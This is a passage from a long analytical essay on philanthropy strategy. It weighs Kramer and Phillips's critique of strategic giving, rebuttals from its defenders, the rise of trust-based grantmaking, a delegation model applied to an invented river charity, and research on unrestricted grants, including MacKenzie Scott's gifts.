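They admit that the donor usually wins such conflicts, and they want donors to earn that power. A funder should start with an open mind and consult widely, preferably in the places where grantees work, making clear that these conversations are not about a possible grant. It should then draft a strategy that states what it will and won't fund, send the draft to the 10 or 20 smartest people it has met, revise it and publish it. By then it will probably have found a few groups whose strategies mostly match its own, and it can give them large, unrestricted grants for several years.

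This advice is sensible, but it addresses an easier question than the one they asked, because no one has to choose between two strategies that match. When the strategies differ, the funder's prevails, though listening may have improved it.

The advice might not help Clasp either. If ten foundations follow it carefully, one may decide that air conditioners in India matter most while another prefers refrigerators in Indonesia, each for good reasons. Clasp would still have ten strategies to serve besides its own. It needs some of those foundations to fund its plan even where they would have chosen differently. Brest had asked funders to accept this slippage fifteen years earlier.

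### Kramer and Phillips

Mark Kramer's views changed the most. In 1999 he and Porter told foundations to find a distinctive strategy, and in 2014 he and his colleagues at FSG told them to let strategy emerge. In 2024 he and Steve Phillips, a political writer and major donor, published *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They wrote that strategic philanthropy had been "astonishingly ineffective" against society's most urgent problems.

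They blamed three assumptions, which they traced to an 1889 essay by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie:

1. the people whom philanthropy helps cannot solve their own problems;
2. wealthy donors have the wisdom and the incentive to solve society's problems;
3. charities are an effective alternative to government.

They challenge the first with randomised trials in which poor people mostly spent unconditional cash well. They also argue, against the second, that success in business does not prepare people to bring about social change, and that the rich tend to avoid solutions that would reduce their own wealth or power.

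They argue against the third by comparing the size of charitable programmes with the size of the need. Nurse Family Partnership, an admired programme that sends nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers, has had nearly thirty years of growth and many millions of dollars in grants. It serves 55,000 mothers a year, while 1.5 million babies are born to low-income American families. More than half of Americans in poverty are children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and federal support for them is about half the average for rich countries. Closing that gap alone would take more than twice what Americans give to all charities.

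Kramer and Phillips then compare giving with national conditions. US charitable giving rose from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period the poverty rate hardly changed, homelessness grew by nearly 600 percent, maternal mortality doubled, and carbon emissions ended about 5 percent higher. Between 1990 and 2022 the country fell from 8th to 31st in an international ranking of social progress. High-ranking countries such as Germany, Japan and those in Scandinavia give far less to charity per person and rely on government instead.

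They propose replacing strategic philanthropy with what they call "empowerment philanthropy". Some of the money would fund unconditional cash payments like those made by GiveDirectly, a charity that had given $580 million to 1.4 million people around the world. Some would help poor families support one another, as in an Oakland project where 25 families met monthly, set their own goals and reported on their progress.

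Kramer and Phillips proposed that foundations put a much larger share of their grants into registering, informing and mobilising voters, so that government would answer to the whole population. In 2022 American foundations spent $408 million on this, out of $105 billion in grants. They thought $5 billion a year would transform elections.

Kramer and Phillips also list collective impact among approaches that have no predetermined outcomes. Kramer and John Kania had popularised the term in 2011 for lasting collaboration between charities, governments and businesses on one problem. Its inclusion is odd because the original version, as Brest describes it, required a common agenda and shared measurement. In the best-known case, which Brest called a collective strategy, the Strive network persuaded more than 300 leaders of local organisations in Cincinnati to pursue a single set of goals for the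 city's schoolchildren, all measured in the same way.

Kramer gave up the belief that funders should discover solutions, test them and help nonprofits spread them. He and Phillips would go further than trust-based philanthropy, because it leaves decisions with nonprofits and they want individuals to make them. But they kept more of the strategic approach than their language suggests. They asked funders to move only a modest percentage of their money away from nonprofit programmes. And a donor who pays to register voters in the hope of a higher minimum wage has still chosen both a goal and a means.

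FSG, the firm that Kramer had co-founded and still chaired, promoted the article with a webinar that drew more than 2,300 registrations. In FSG's *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong Webinar Transcript* (2024), its chief executive, John Harper, conceded that the strategies FSG had recommended to clients had not produced the large-scale change needed. He recommended making strategy jointly with others and treating it as "a compass, not a map". FSG had given similar advice in 2014, when Schambra complained that consultants could walk away from the damage their product did and sell a new version of it.

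### The defence

Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky, who both worked at the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, a strategic funder, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They called the article "an almost cartoonish caricature" of what they did.

Nelson and Twersky knew of no foundation, however large, that thought it could replace government. Foundations try to unlock public money and fill the gaps it leaves. Their main example was COVAX, an international programme to which philanthropy was a major contributor. It delivered nearly 2 billion doses of Covid vaccine to 146 countries and averted an estimated 2.7 million deaths in poorer ones. They also described foundations helping poor communities claim a share of the $394 billion in clean-energy incentives Congress approved in 2022.

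Nelson and Twersky accused Kramer and Phillips of choosing a tactic on voting before understanding the problem. Mobilising voters raises turnout, but partisan primaries and single-member districts would still reward extreme candidates, and many foundations were working with officials of both parties to change those rules. In Nelson and Twersky's view, philanthropy is strategic when funders study a problem before choosing a remedy.

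Defenders of strategic philanthropy saw cash transfers as something their approach had made possible, not as an alternative to it. GiveDirectly had started with grants from Google and then from Good Ventures, a foundation, and strategic foundations were paying for its twelve-year study of basic income.

Nelson and Twersky also listed successes that the article had left out. Philanthropy had helped build hospice care and spread 911 emergency lines and CPR across the United States. It had supported the campaigns against apartheid and for same-sex marriage, and had revived global immunisation against polio.

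They said their own foundation needs a strategy because it can't fund everything, and that it reads the research and consults nonprofits, community leaders and experts before setting one. Afterwards it gathers feedback from grantees and helps them collect feedback from the people they serve. They advised funders not to get too attached to their own ideas, never to micromanage, and to use measurement to learn, not to prove a point. They believed "fervently" in both strategy and community agency, and thought Kramer and Phillips had presented a false choice between them.

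Ruth Levine (2024) made a similar objection in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*. She wrote that strategic philanthropy requires only a goal, a theory about how to reach it, and a way to measure progress and adjust. By that definition, empowerment philanthropy "sounds like a strategy to me". Levine, who worked at the Packard Foundation, had recommended some grants of that kind herself. Her definition is loose enough, though, to cover nearly any foundation with a plan, including those Kramer and Phillips had in mind.

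In *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)*, Buchanan (2024) counted four supposedly new approaches that Kramer had offered funders in 25 years, often in tension with one another. In 1999 Kramer and Porter had wanted foundations to act like investment advisers, but Kramer now asked where the evidence was that business skills carry over to social progress. Buchanan didn't object to people changing their minds, but he wanted Kramer to say plainly that he had changed his. Kramer did write that the conclusion was hard for a longtime proponent of strategic philanthropy to reach, but he said much less about how his earlier advice had harmed the people who followed it.

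### Flat lines and lists of victories

Kramer and Phillips briefly acknowledge in their article that conditions might have worsened even more without philanthropy. That possibility undermines most of what they infer from the national figures.

Suppose charities kept a million Americans a year out of poverty. In a country of about 333 million people, that would lower the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, a change that a mild recession could hide. Or suppose Nurse Family Partnership halved some serious childhood illness in the families it visits. If those families were typical, cases among all low-income babies would fall by less than 2 percent. A programme can work very well and still barely change national rates because it is small. The national figures therefore support Kramer and Phillips's claim that philanthropy is too small to solve national problems, but not their claim that it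 has been ineffective.

The figures also don't isolate strategic philanthropy. By Kramer and Phillips's count, nearly two-thirds of American giving goes to religion, universities, the arts, medical research and international causes. About $150 billion a year is aimed directly at the problems they discuss, and much of that must come from donors who never compare charities. If strategic giving is a small part of the total, growth in total giving is weak evidence about strategic giving.

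The choice of starting year matters too. American carbon emissions were slightly higher in 2022 than in 1980, but well below their peak in 2007, the year foundations received *Design to Win*. Someone who started the comparison in 2007 could credit climate funders with a large fall in emissions, but the evidence would be just as bad.

Government would fail the same test, since federal spending on health care and income support also grew enormously after 1980 while the poverty rate barely moved. Kramer and Phillips don't conclude that this spending was useless, and they have better evidence that government spending works. When Congress expanded the Child Tax Credit during the pandemic, child poverty halved, and when the expansion ended, child poverty went straight back up. Because the policy started and stopped so abruptly, it gives a rough idea of what would have happened without it. The comparison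 between countries can't show this, since Americans may donate more because their government provides less.

RAND's comparison of the Gates Foundation's schools with similar schools elsewhere is better evidence against a strategic funder than anything in the 2024 article.

Kramer and Phillips's evidence for their alternative is uneven. The strongest evidence in the article comes from trials of cash payments, which had control groups. In Oakland, household incomes rose 40 percent in three years, but Kramer and Phillips report no comparison group, and families willing to meet every month and track their savings may have been unusually likely to do well anyway.

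Their main example of voter mobilisation is the New Georgia Project, which had an annual budget of $13 million. They report that the number of voters of colour rose from 625,000 in 2016 to 915,000 in 2020, and they credit the extra turnout with deciding two Senate races and, through them, with a $500 billion law. At the FSG webinar, Phillips recalled asking the project's founder, Stacey Abrams, whether she had turned his first $20,000 grant into $2 trillion of federal spending. That would be $100 million for every dollar, far more than the 1,000 to 1 that Harvey claimed in 2004. When a Senate majority depends on one or two seats, every group that worked on a close race can claim the whole result. Georgia is also a single success, chosen after the outcome was known.

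The defenders' lists have the same fault. Nelson and Twersky present hospice care as an achievement of strategic philanthropy, yet Scanlon cited the first American hospice as an example of what his foundation could do when it had no strategy and took its chances. They also credit careful strategy for same-sex marriage, but Brest himself had conceded that early funders of such movements may have done little more than back leaders they trusted. The estimate of deaths averted by COVAX at least accounts for what would have happened without the programme, but it covers the whole programme, and governments paid for most of that.

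The argument about cash is easier to settle because the funder and the recipient make separate choices. A foundation that pays for cash transfers chooses a goal and a means, usually after studying the evidence, and the family that receives the money decides what to buy. Nelson and Twersky are right that strategic funders can work this way, but Kramer and Phillips are also right that most grants still pay for services chosen by someone other than the recipients.

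### What Hewlett did

The flexible share of the Hewlett Foundation's grants was almost half in the early 2000s and nearly three-fourths of $631 million in 2024, the latest figure on its website as of August 2026. The comparison is rough because Hewlett doesn't define "flexible" for 2024, but its practice has moved in the direction Brest recommended. Its flexible share was also well above other foundations' before any strategic funder or adviser published regrets.

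Other funders increased their unrestricted support later. According to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), the median foundation in its surveys put 20 percent of its grant budget into unrestricted support in both 2008 and 2017, and 38 percent in 2025. In November 2026 the Ford Foundation set a minimum of 50 percent for multi-year unrestricted support across its grants worldwide.

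Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president in 2014, said that strategies usually shift from small project grants to larger unrestricted ones, and he took the absence of that shift as a warning that a strategy was failing. He said this had happened with an initiative, which Hewlett closed, to improve the information available to donors and nonprofits. He also worried when a mature strategy had only long unrestricted grants, because that suggested staff had stopped looking for new ideas. He reported that Hewlett ranked in the top quarter of foundations in grantee surveys on whether grantees felt pressure to change their priorities.

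Hewlett still chooses goals, and by late 2024 it had revised its climate strategy. In *Moving from commitment to action*, the foundation promises a flexible approach and emphasizes sharing the benefits of clean energy fairly to build broad public support. That is close to what Skocpol said the cap-and-trade campaign had lacked.

In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation announced a five-year, $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, covering artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing. The initiative followed the pattern Larry Kramer had described. According to the announcement, the foundation began in February with $10 million in exploratory grants to organisations including Stanford's Hoover Institution, and planned to award another $10 million in such grants by the end of the year.

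Some funders had no regrets. In 2014, the Rockefeller Foundation was FSG's main example of emergent strategy. In a 2023 Chronicle of Philanthropy interview headlined *No Apologies*, the foundation's president, Rajiv Shah, defended setting strategy from the top, while other large donors talked of sharing power with their grantees.

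## Trust-based philanthropy, 2014 to 2026

By the time Shah gave that interview, the talk of sharing power had a name, "trust-based philanthropy," which the Whitman Institute, a small foundation in San Francisco, had begun using for its own approach in 2014. Supporters argue that grantees know better than funders how to use the money and, separately, that funders have too much power over grantees.

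### From one foundation to a pledge

The Whitman Institute ran its own small programmes until its founder, Fred Whitman, died in 2004 and left it more money. John Esterle, its director, then turned it into a grantmaker. Esterle writes in *The Power of Giving Up Power* that unrestricted and multi-year grants "just made inherent sense" to him from the start.

After the financial crash the institute decided to spend all its money and close by 2022, and it asked its grantees how to use the remaining years. In the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *The Origins of Trust-Based Philanthropy* (2023), Pia Infante, who led the institute with Esterle, recalls that the grantees urged it to persuade other funders to copy it and did not want its gravestone to read "they were one of the good ones". The word "trust" came up so often in a survey of grantees that Esterle and Infante adopted it, although they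 would probably have chosen "relationship-based". The survey covered only groups the institute had picked, so it could not show how the approach looked to groups it had passed over.

In January 2020, seven foundations put $1.5 million into a five-year campaign called the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Push for More Trust in Relationships With Nonprofits* (2020). Two months later, the Covid-19 pandemic gave the campaign an unexpected opportunity. The Ford Foundation and the Council on Foundations, a membership body, drew up a pledge after talking with the Project, and more than 40 foundations initially signed it. The Ford Foundation's *Top Foundations Pledge Flexible Funding to Grantees in Wake of COVID-19 Crisis* lists eight commitments, including loosening restrictions on existing grants, making new grants as unrestricted as possible,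 postponing reports and site visits, and considering whether to keep some of the changes "in more stable times".

Nearly 800 foundations had signed the pledge by December. University of Washington researchers surveyed the 500 largest American foundations, and 138 replied. *Pledge Asking Foundations to Loosen Grant Restrictions Is Working, Report Shows* (Theis, 2020) reports that nearly 93 percent of the 42 signatories that replied said they had loosened or dropped restrictions on existing grants, compared with 67 percent of the 96 non-signatories. Foundations that already wanted to loosen their grants were the most likely to sign, so this difference is weak evidence for the headline's claim that the pledge was working. Since two-thirds of the non-signatories also loosened or dropped restrictions, the pandemic probably mattered more than the pledge. The researchers also could not tell how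 much any foundation had changed, because a foundation would have answered yes whether it amended one grant or hundreds.

### One grant, from selection to renewal

The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Six Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking* recommends more than sending money and asking no questions, which is what some donors think trusting a grantee means. A grant to the Alder River Trust, the invented charity that tries to keep fertiliser out of a river, can illustrate all six practices.

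The foundation begins with the practice called *do the homework*. Before taking up any of the trust's time, foundation staff read the trust's tax filings and a proposal the trust wrote for another funder, and they talk to farmers along the river.

This kind of homework favours groups that staff already have some way of hearing about. A guide published by the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project (2022) reports no consensus on whether funders should accept open applications or work by invitation. If 100 groups each spend 20 hours on an open application and five receive grants, the other 95 have wasted 1,900 hours in total. Invitations avoid this waste but exclude good groups that nobody at the foundation has met. A foundation could instead take a one-hour inquiry from anyone and then ask ten groups for full applications. For the same 100 groups, this would take 300 hours in all, and groups the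 foundation didn't know could still apply.

Grantmaking built on relationships probably carries a greater risk of funding friends, because people more easily trust those they know. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024) found that family foundation boards already recruit even their independent members mainly through personal networks.

*Multi-year, unrestricted funding* comes next. The foundation gives the trust $100,000 a year for three years. The trust hires a hydrologist. When a flood washes away its new hedges in the second year, the trust pays to replant them without asking anyone's permission.

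To *simplify and streamline paperwork*, the foundation replaces the written report with a conversation about what the trust has learned, as the Whitman Institute did. Producing written evidence can be expensive for a small charity. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *2025 National Study of Philanthropic Practice* (2025) found that 80 percent of funders require grantees to carry out evaluations, while 38 percent provide no money for them.

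The foundation must also *be transparent and responsive*, which includes giving bad news early. The Whitman Institute told its grantees about ten years in advance that it would close. To *solicit and act on feedback*, the foundation invites anonymous criticism from the trust and its other grantees and makes changes in response. It can also *offer support beyond the check* by introducing the trust to other funders or paying for its exhausted director to go on a retreat. Such help matters most to groups with few contacts, though a charity may find it awkward to refuse an offer from its funder.

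After three years the foundation has to decide whether to renew the grant, and none of the six practices covers that decision. Critics worry that weak groups will survive. Suppose the foundation makes ten such grants, and two of the groups turn out in the first year to be achieving nothing. With one-year grants, it would lose $200,000 before it could stop. With three-year grants, it would lose $600,000, an extra $400,000 out of the $3 million total. In exchange, the other eight groups can hire people and plan ahead. Whether that is worth the extra loss depends on how much more they achieve with this kind of funding, which researchers have tried to measure.

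A funder can look for weak nonprofits without much paperwork. Brest points to five questions that three American charity-information groups ask nonprofits: what they aim to accomplish, how, with what capabilities, how they will know if they are making progress, and what they have and haven't accomplished so far. He would refuse to fund an organisation that could not answer them satisfactorily. A trust-based funder could ask all five in an hour's conversation, and the answer to the last is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to renew a grant.

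### The argument from knowledge

The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *5 Myths of Conventional Philanthropy* (2024) argues that nonprofit leaders work on their mission all day and are "much better equipped than we are" to decide how to use a grant. On this view, restricted grants are riskier than unrestricted ones because they may keep a grantee from its most important work. But a grantee's goals may differ slightly from its funder's. The economist Wouter Dessein analysed this trade-off in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), which examines when a manager should leave a decision to a subordinate who knows more.

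A simple version of Dessein's model fits the Alder River Trust. The trust plants strips of grass between the fields and the river to catch fertiliser. The best width for a strip, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 means 10 metres. The trust knows *x* and the foundation doesn't. Because its members like wildlife, the trust prefers strips wider than *x* by an amount *b*. The foundation's loss is the square of the gap between the actual width and *x*, so one large error is worse than several small ones.

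If the foundation lets the trust decide, every strip is too wide by *b* and the loss is *b*². If the foundation decides without knowing *x*, its best choice is the middle, 0.5, and its average loss is:

∫₀¹ (*x* − 0.5)² d*x* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The foundation should therefore delegate when *b*² is less than 1/12, that is, when *b* is below about 0.29. In this example, it should leave the decision to the trust unless they disagree quite a lot, because guessing the width itself works better only if the trust wants strips more than 2.9 metres too wide.

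Dessein also models a funder that consults its grantees before deciding, instead of guessing, and shows that it gets only limited information from them. The trust knows that the foundation will make the final choice, so it has a reason to exaggerate, and the foundation has a reason to discount what it hears. If *b* is 0.1, or one metre, the trust can credibly convey at most whether the best width is under or over 3 metres. The foundation then chooses 1.5 metres or 6.5. The table gives its average loss under each arrangement.

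| Gap in preferences (*b*) | Let the grantee decide | Consult, then decide | Decide without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Delegation works better than consultation whenever the two sides are close enough for consultation to convey any information. When they are more than 0.25 apart, the foundation learns nothing by asking.

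The model understates the value of consultation, because it assumes that the foundation can't check what the trust tells it. A real foundation can measure a few strips or ask a rival expert. Brest and Harvey also advised funders to make clear that early conversations are not about a possible grant, which gives people less reason to exaggerate. A foundation with expert staff may already know a good deal. If its own research narrows the best width to a range of 5 metres, the loss from deciding alone falls by three-quarters, and delegation is better only if the trust's preferred width is within about 1.4 metres of the foundation's.

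A more serious omission is the choice of whom to trust. The foundation in the model knows how far the trust's wishes differ from its own and that the trust is competent. Suppose instead that most of its possible grantees are only 0.1 away from its own preference but a few are 0.8 away, and it can't tell which are which. Because the loss is the square of the difference, delegating to everyone is worse than deciding blind if those few make up more than about 12 percent of the group. The Project defends trust partly by saying that the vast majority of nonprofit leaders believe passionately in their work. Even if that is true, the funder still has to find the exceptions for the argument from knowledge to hold, so a funder that gives up control after making a grant has to choose grantees more carefully.

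The model also leaves out what a funder can see across a whole field. The Alder River Trust may know how wide its strips should be, while a foundation with grants on twenty rivers may have noticed that limiting fertiliser sales would do more good than strips of any width. The best action is then outside the range of options the trust is considering. Brest's foundation acted as a general contractor in this situation, and deferring to any one grantee would not have produced that campaign.

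A funder that sees the work of many grantees can share what it knows with them instead of using it to direct them. At one regional meeting in 2017, the McCune foundation in New Mexico had 16 grantees compare their work with one another instead of presenting it to the foundation. Darling and colleagues report that staff came to see how groups with different missions could work towards common goals. Such a meeting seems a good way to give grantees some of the funder's knowledge, though it is less likely to help when one of the groups should close.

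### The argument from power

In the model, every departure from the foundation's wishes counts as a loss, even if the trust and everyone who lives by the river want wider strips. Supporters of the argument from power reject that standard. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *It's time to address power and build equity in philanthropy* describes the approach as fundamentally about "redistributing power". Infante says the movement answers to nonprofits and social movements, and that she will judge its success by whether nonprofits widely report a shift in power.

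Both sides of this argument can cite the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, which was campaigning hard against lynching in the early 1920s. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, used its money to steer the NAACP away from its work against racial violence and towards education, the fund's own priority. Francis calls this *movement capture*, in which a funder uses its influence to shape the agenda of an organisation that depends on it.

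Brest considers the NAACP lawyers' later campaign against segregated schools, which led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model of strategy. This is compatible with Francis's account, because Brest praises the means and Francis objects to how the organisation came to adopt its goal. Of the four decisions, the lawyers had a great deal of freedom over means, but that does not address Francis's objection.

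The victory in *Brown* doesn't refute Francis's argument either, since nobody can know what the NAACP would have achieved against lynching with the same money. But the Garland Fund may have been right about the odds, since opponents in the Senate had blocked a federal anti-lynching bill in 1922 and Congress did not pass such a law until 2022. It is also hard to say how far the NAACP was captured and how far it was persuaded. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP through the 1920s, sat on the Garland Fund's board and had some say in its decisions, but he also needed money for the NAACP.

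An unrestricted grant would have left the decision to the NAACP. If its leaders had still chosen education, the lawsuits might have been the same, but Francis would have had much less to object to. Trust-based grants have this advantage even when they don't produce better results.

However, making grants unrestricted would not have stopped a determined funder from steering the movement. A foundation that cared only about schools could have given an unrestricted grant to another organisation that already worked on them, and the NAACP would have kept its agenda but lost the money. If several large funders choose grantees this way, they can change a movement's priorities as effectively as the Garland Fund did, without attaching a condition to any grant.

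Funders who take this objection seriously must also share the choice of grantees. In participatory grantmaking, people outside the foundation help decide who gets the money. In 2025, 42 percent of the funders surveyed by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations used it to some extent. In New Mexico, grantees asked McCune to gather more funders to hear about their work. Its director told them to organise the event themselves and promised to come. Eleven months later, 102 people from 52 nonprofits and 11 funders met and voted on which proposal should receive a $20,000 grant. Foundations find it much easier to share a decision of that size than one about most of their budget.

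There is also a gap between nonprofits and the people they serve. If a charity's director is as remote from local people as the foundation is, an unrestricted grant shifts power from the foundation to the charity without giving local people any more of it. Kramer and Phillips complained that trust-based philanthropy goes no further than the nonprofit. Bridgespan (2024) similarly calls an exclusive focus on donors and the groups they fund "myopic" at a time when many donors avoid the rules meant to hold them accountable to the public. It suggests that philanthropists should perhaps report and disclose more themselves, without passing the burden on to grantees.

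### Spread, retreat and a lawsuit

Survey results differ on how far foundations have changed. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations found a large rise in unrestricted support between 2017 and 2025. It also found that 87 percent of funders made at least some multi-year grants, up from 79 percent. In a 2025 survey of 227 leaders of larger foundations, reported by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, 42 percent said they had given more unrestricted grants than in previous years, and 28 percent said they had given more multi-year grants. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, one of the largest American health funders, increased unrestricted support from 0.3 percent of its grantmaking in 2016 to 21 percent in 2025.

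But the National Center for Family Philanthropy found that the rate at which family foundations give unrestricted and multi-year grants has fallen steadily since 2015. The surveys cover different kinds of foundation, so both findings could be right. Foundations that are proud of their flexible grants may also be more willing to answer a survey about them.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy* reports an internal poll of the Project's own members. More than two-thirds had introduced or increased unrestricted support, but only about a third made most of their grants both unrestricted and multi-year. Many funders seem to have adopted the parts of the approach that are easiest to reverse. A one-year unrestricted grant lets the grantee decide how to spend the money, but the funder can still end its support the next year.

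Public support from funders has become harder to win. In March 2025 the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project launched a second pledge, asking funders to stand by nonprofits in response to the federal administration's actions. Just over 200 signed, most of them small or midsize, compared with nearly 800 in 2020. According to the Project's *What We Carry Forward*, some funders could not get their boards to approve the larger commitments, and others feared becoming targets. Some foundations in politically divided areas give long, unrestricted grants but avoid the "trust-based" label. Signature counts therefore miss some funders who work this way, and counting everyone who uses the label can include some who don't.

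By early 2026 the Project's leaders saw narratives and practices across the sector "reinforcing distrust and control". That year, four trustees of the Winthrop Rockefeller Foundation in Arkansas, including the founder's daughter-in-law, Lisenne Rockefeller, sued six new board members and the foundation's former president. Daniels reports in *Foundation and Nonprofit Leaders Look to Educate Congress on Philanthropy* that the four accused the other side of illegally installing a new chief executive and called trust-based grantmaking "reckless", arguing that unrestricted grants did not hold grantees to account. Naomi Riley of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Daniels that boards that give this way have "outsourced their responsibility" to grantees.

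The charge against unrestricted grants looks weak. Tax law allows them, other foundations have made them for decades, and a board that picks its grantees carefully and reviews their work is still doing its job. The complaint about how the foundation chose its new chief executive is more troubling. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch*, whose author is a critic of the approach, the selection committee included several leaders of organisations the foundation funds. Grantees have an obvious interest in who will decide on their next grant. That conflict of interest would exist even if every grant were restricted, but it is more likely to arise at a foundation that sets out to share power with its grantees.

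The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Trust-Based Philanthropy Is Not on Trial* calls the case a board power struggle and denies that the approach means "boards ceding decision making entirely to communities". This description is more modest than "redistributing power" and probably closer to what most trust-based funders do. The court twice refused to block the new board members and chief executive. In mid-November 2026 the Council on Foundations' *Court Cases We Are Monitoring* listed no final decision, and the foundation was still operating under its new leadership.

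## What studies of unrestricted grants found, 2006 to 2026

Since the early 2000s, the Center for Effective Philanthropy has studied whether charities do more good with unrestricted money, mostly by asking grantees and funders what they think. Other researchers have since examined charities' tax returns. Charities clearly prefer large unrestricted grants and grow when they get them, but it is much less clear how much of the benefit comes from the lack of restrictions.

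### Ratings from 15,000 grantees

Between 2003 and 2005 the Center surveyed 31,586 grantees of 163 mostly large American foundations, and 63 percent replied. *In Search of Impact* (Huang, Buchanan and Buteau, 2006) analysed the 14,892 replies about either project or unrestricted grants. On a scale from 1 to 7, grantees with unrestricted grants rated the foundation's impact on their organisation 6.2 on average, and those with project grants rated it 5.9.

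Huang and colleagues considered that difference slight. Ratings depended much more on whether the foundation's staff were fair and responsive, how clearly they explained its goals, and how well they knew the field. When the Center asked grantees how their funder could improve, only 3 percent of the suggestions were about the type of support.

One reason is that most grants were too small and short for restrictions to matter much. The median unrestricted grant was $50,000, the typical one covered 4 percent of the grantee's annual budget, and nearly half of all grants lasted a year. Average ratings ranged from 5.0 for one-year grants under $10,000 to 6.6 for grants of at least $150,000 that lasted five years or more. Unrestricted grants tended to earn better ratings than project grants when they were also large and long.

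The study can't show that large, long, unrestricted grants caused the high ratings, because the foundations chose who received them. Grantees with unrestricted money had longer histories with their funders. A foundation probably gives its best grants to groups it already likes, and those groups have good reason to like the foundation. The ratings also measure the foundation's effect on the organisation, which can become stronger without doing more for the people it serves.

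The difference in paperwork is easier to interpret. Grantees spent an average of 63 hours on the foundation's administrative requirements for a project grant and 40 hours for an unrestricted one. The longer relationships may also explain some of that gap, since a funder asks fewer questions of a charity it knows well.

### Why few grants were both long and unrestricted

Foundations largely ignored the 2006 advice to combine length, size and flexibility. Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020), in *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, examined grants from the ten years before the pandemic. Of these, 57 percent lasted at least two years and 21 percent were unrestricted, but only 12.4 percent were both. If foundations had decided on length and restrictions independently, about 12 percent would have been both.

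To find out why, the Center surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers and 212 nonprofit leaders in the winter of 2019–20. Among the chief executives, 63 percent wanted more of their grantees to have multi-year unrestricted grants. Yet of those whose foundations already made such grants, only 17 percent expected to make more the next year.

No common obstacle explained the gap. Few chief executives mentioned their boards, and program officers were keener on these grants than chief executives thought, although some people had suspected boards of blocking the change and others had suspected program officers. Only 21 of 109 chief executives whose foundations made such grants, or were about to, had met any barrier. Most of those whose foundations didn't make them said the idea did not fit their approach. Among nonprofit leaders, 29 percent blamed foundations' lack of trust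 and wish to keep control.

Buteau and colleagues called the lack of change "frankly difficult to comprehend", but their survey suggests a fairly ordinary reason. Chief executives most often thought that one-year grants were better at keeping a foundation free to respond to new opportunities. A long unrestricted grant gives some of that freedom to the grantee, so a chief executive can sincerely approve of such grants and still delay making them. Approval is also easy to express in a survey, particularly one about flexible funding that the Ford Foundation paid for, and only 28 percent of the chief executives replied.

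The gap remained after the pandemic. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, fewer than half of the nearly 300 nonprofits the Center surveyed in 2023 reported getting more multi-year grants with fewer restrictions than the year before.

Program officers mentioned their existing relationship with the grantee more often than any other factor in deciding who should get a multi-year unrestricted grant. Ordinary grants are therefore a poor way to study the effect of unrestricted money. A better case would be a donor who gave a lot of unrestricted money to charities that weren't expecting any.

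### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations between 2020 and early 2025. Her advisers usually researched charities quietly before telling them about the money, which many did not expect. Recipients could spend it on anything, at any time, and had to report little or nothing.

*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) completed the Center's three-year study of these gifts. In mid-2024, 813 recipients responded to a survey, 43 percent of those invited. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget the year before. By comparison, the median grant from the larger foundations in the Center's records is $123,000.

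Seventy percent of recipients' leaders said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission or would do so. More than a third felt less burned out, and about two-thirds had hired staff with the money, typically two people. Tax returns also show that the median recipient's spending rose by nearly 50 percent in the two years after the gift, compared with about 25 percent at similar charities without one, and that recipients then had twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

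There is much less evidence about the people these charities serve. One organisation went from serving 6,000 people a year to 16,000, and another opened a clinic. But 44 percent of recipients tracked the effect of the gift by counting clients, 24 percent carried out an impact evaluation, and 2 percent ran a randomised trial. About a third collected no information. A count of clients mainly shows that a charity has grown, as expected after a gift worth most of its annual budget.

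Recipients also had reasons to be positive. Although the Center worked independently of Scott, a charity that hoped for a second gift from her had little to gain by complaining about the first. The Center could check whether large or foreign charities were less likely to reply, but not whether disappointed ones were. Scott had given the Center $10 million, although other donors paid for the study.

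Smith Arrillaga and colleagues report similar results from two other funders. The Ford Foundation's Building Institutions and Networks programme, known as BUILD, gave large unrestricted grants to organisations it had vetted, as did the Ballmer Group, the philanthropy of former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie. Unlike Scott, both set a period for spending the money. The consulting firm NIRAS's final evaluation of BUILD, published in 2022, was a developmental evaluation, a type intended mainly to help a programme improve while it is running. A five-year analysis of the Ballmer grants found that the problems donors often predict, such as overloaded leaders and strained relations with other charities, had mostly not appeared.

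This agreement suggests that good charities can handle a lot of money. It is weaker evidence about the effect of restrictions, because all three funders gave unusually large sums to organisations they had picked carefully.

### A comparison with matched charities

The most rigorous study of Scott's gifts, *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh 2025), uses only tax returns. Walsh compared 567 charities that received gifts between 2020 and 2022 with charities that didn't. The gifts averaged $8.4 million, or 97 percent of the recipient's 2019 revenue. Walsh matched each recipient to four non-recipients with similar spending, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers over the previous four years, then compared how much each group changed. If a recipient's spending rose by $3 million while its matches' spending rose by $1 million, Walsh would attribute $2 million of the increase to the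 gift.

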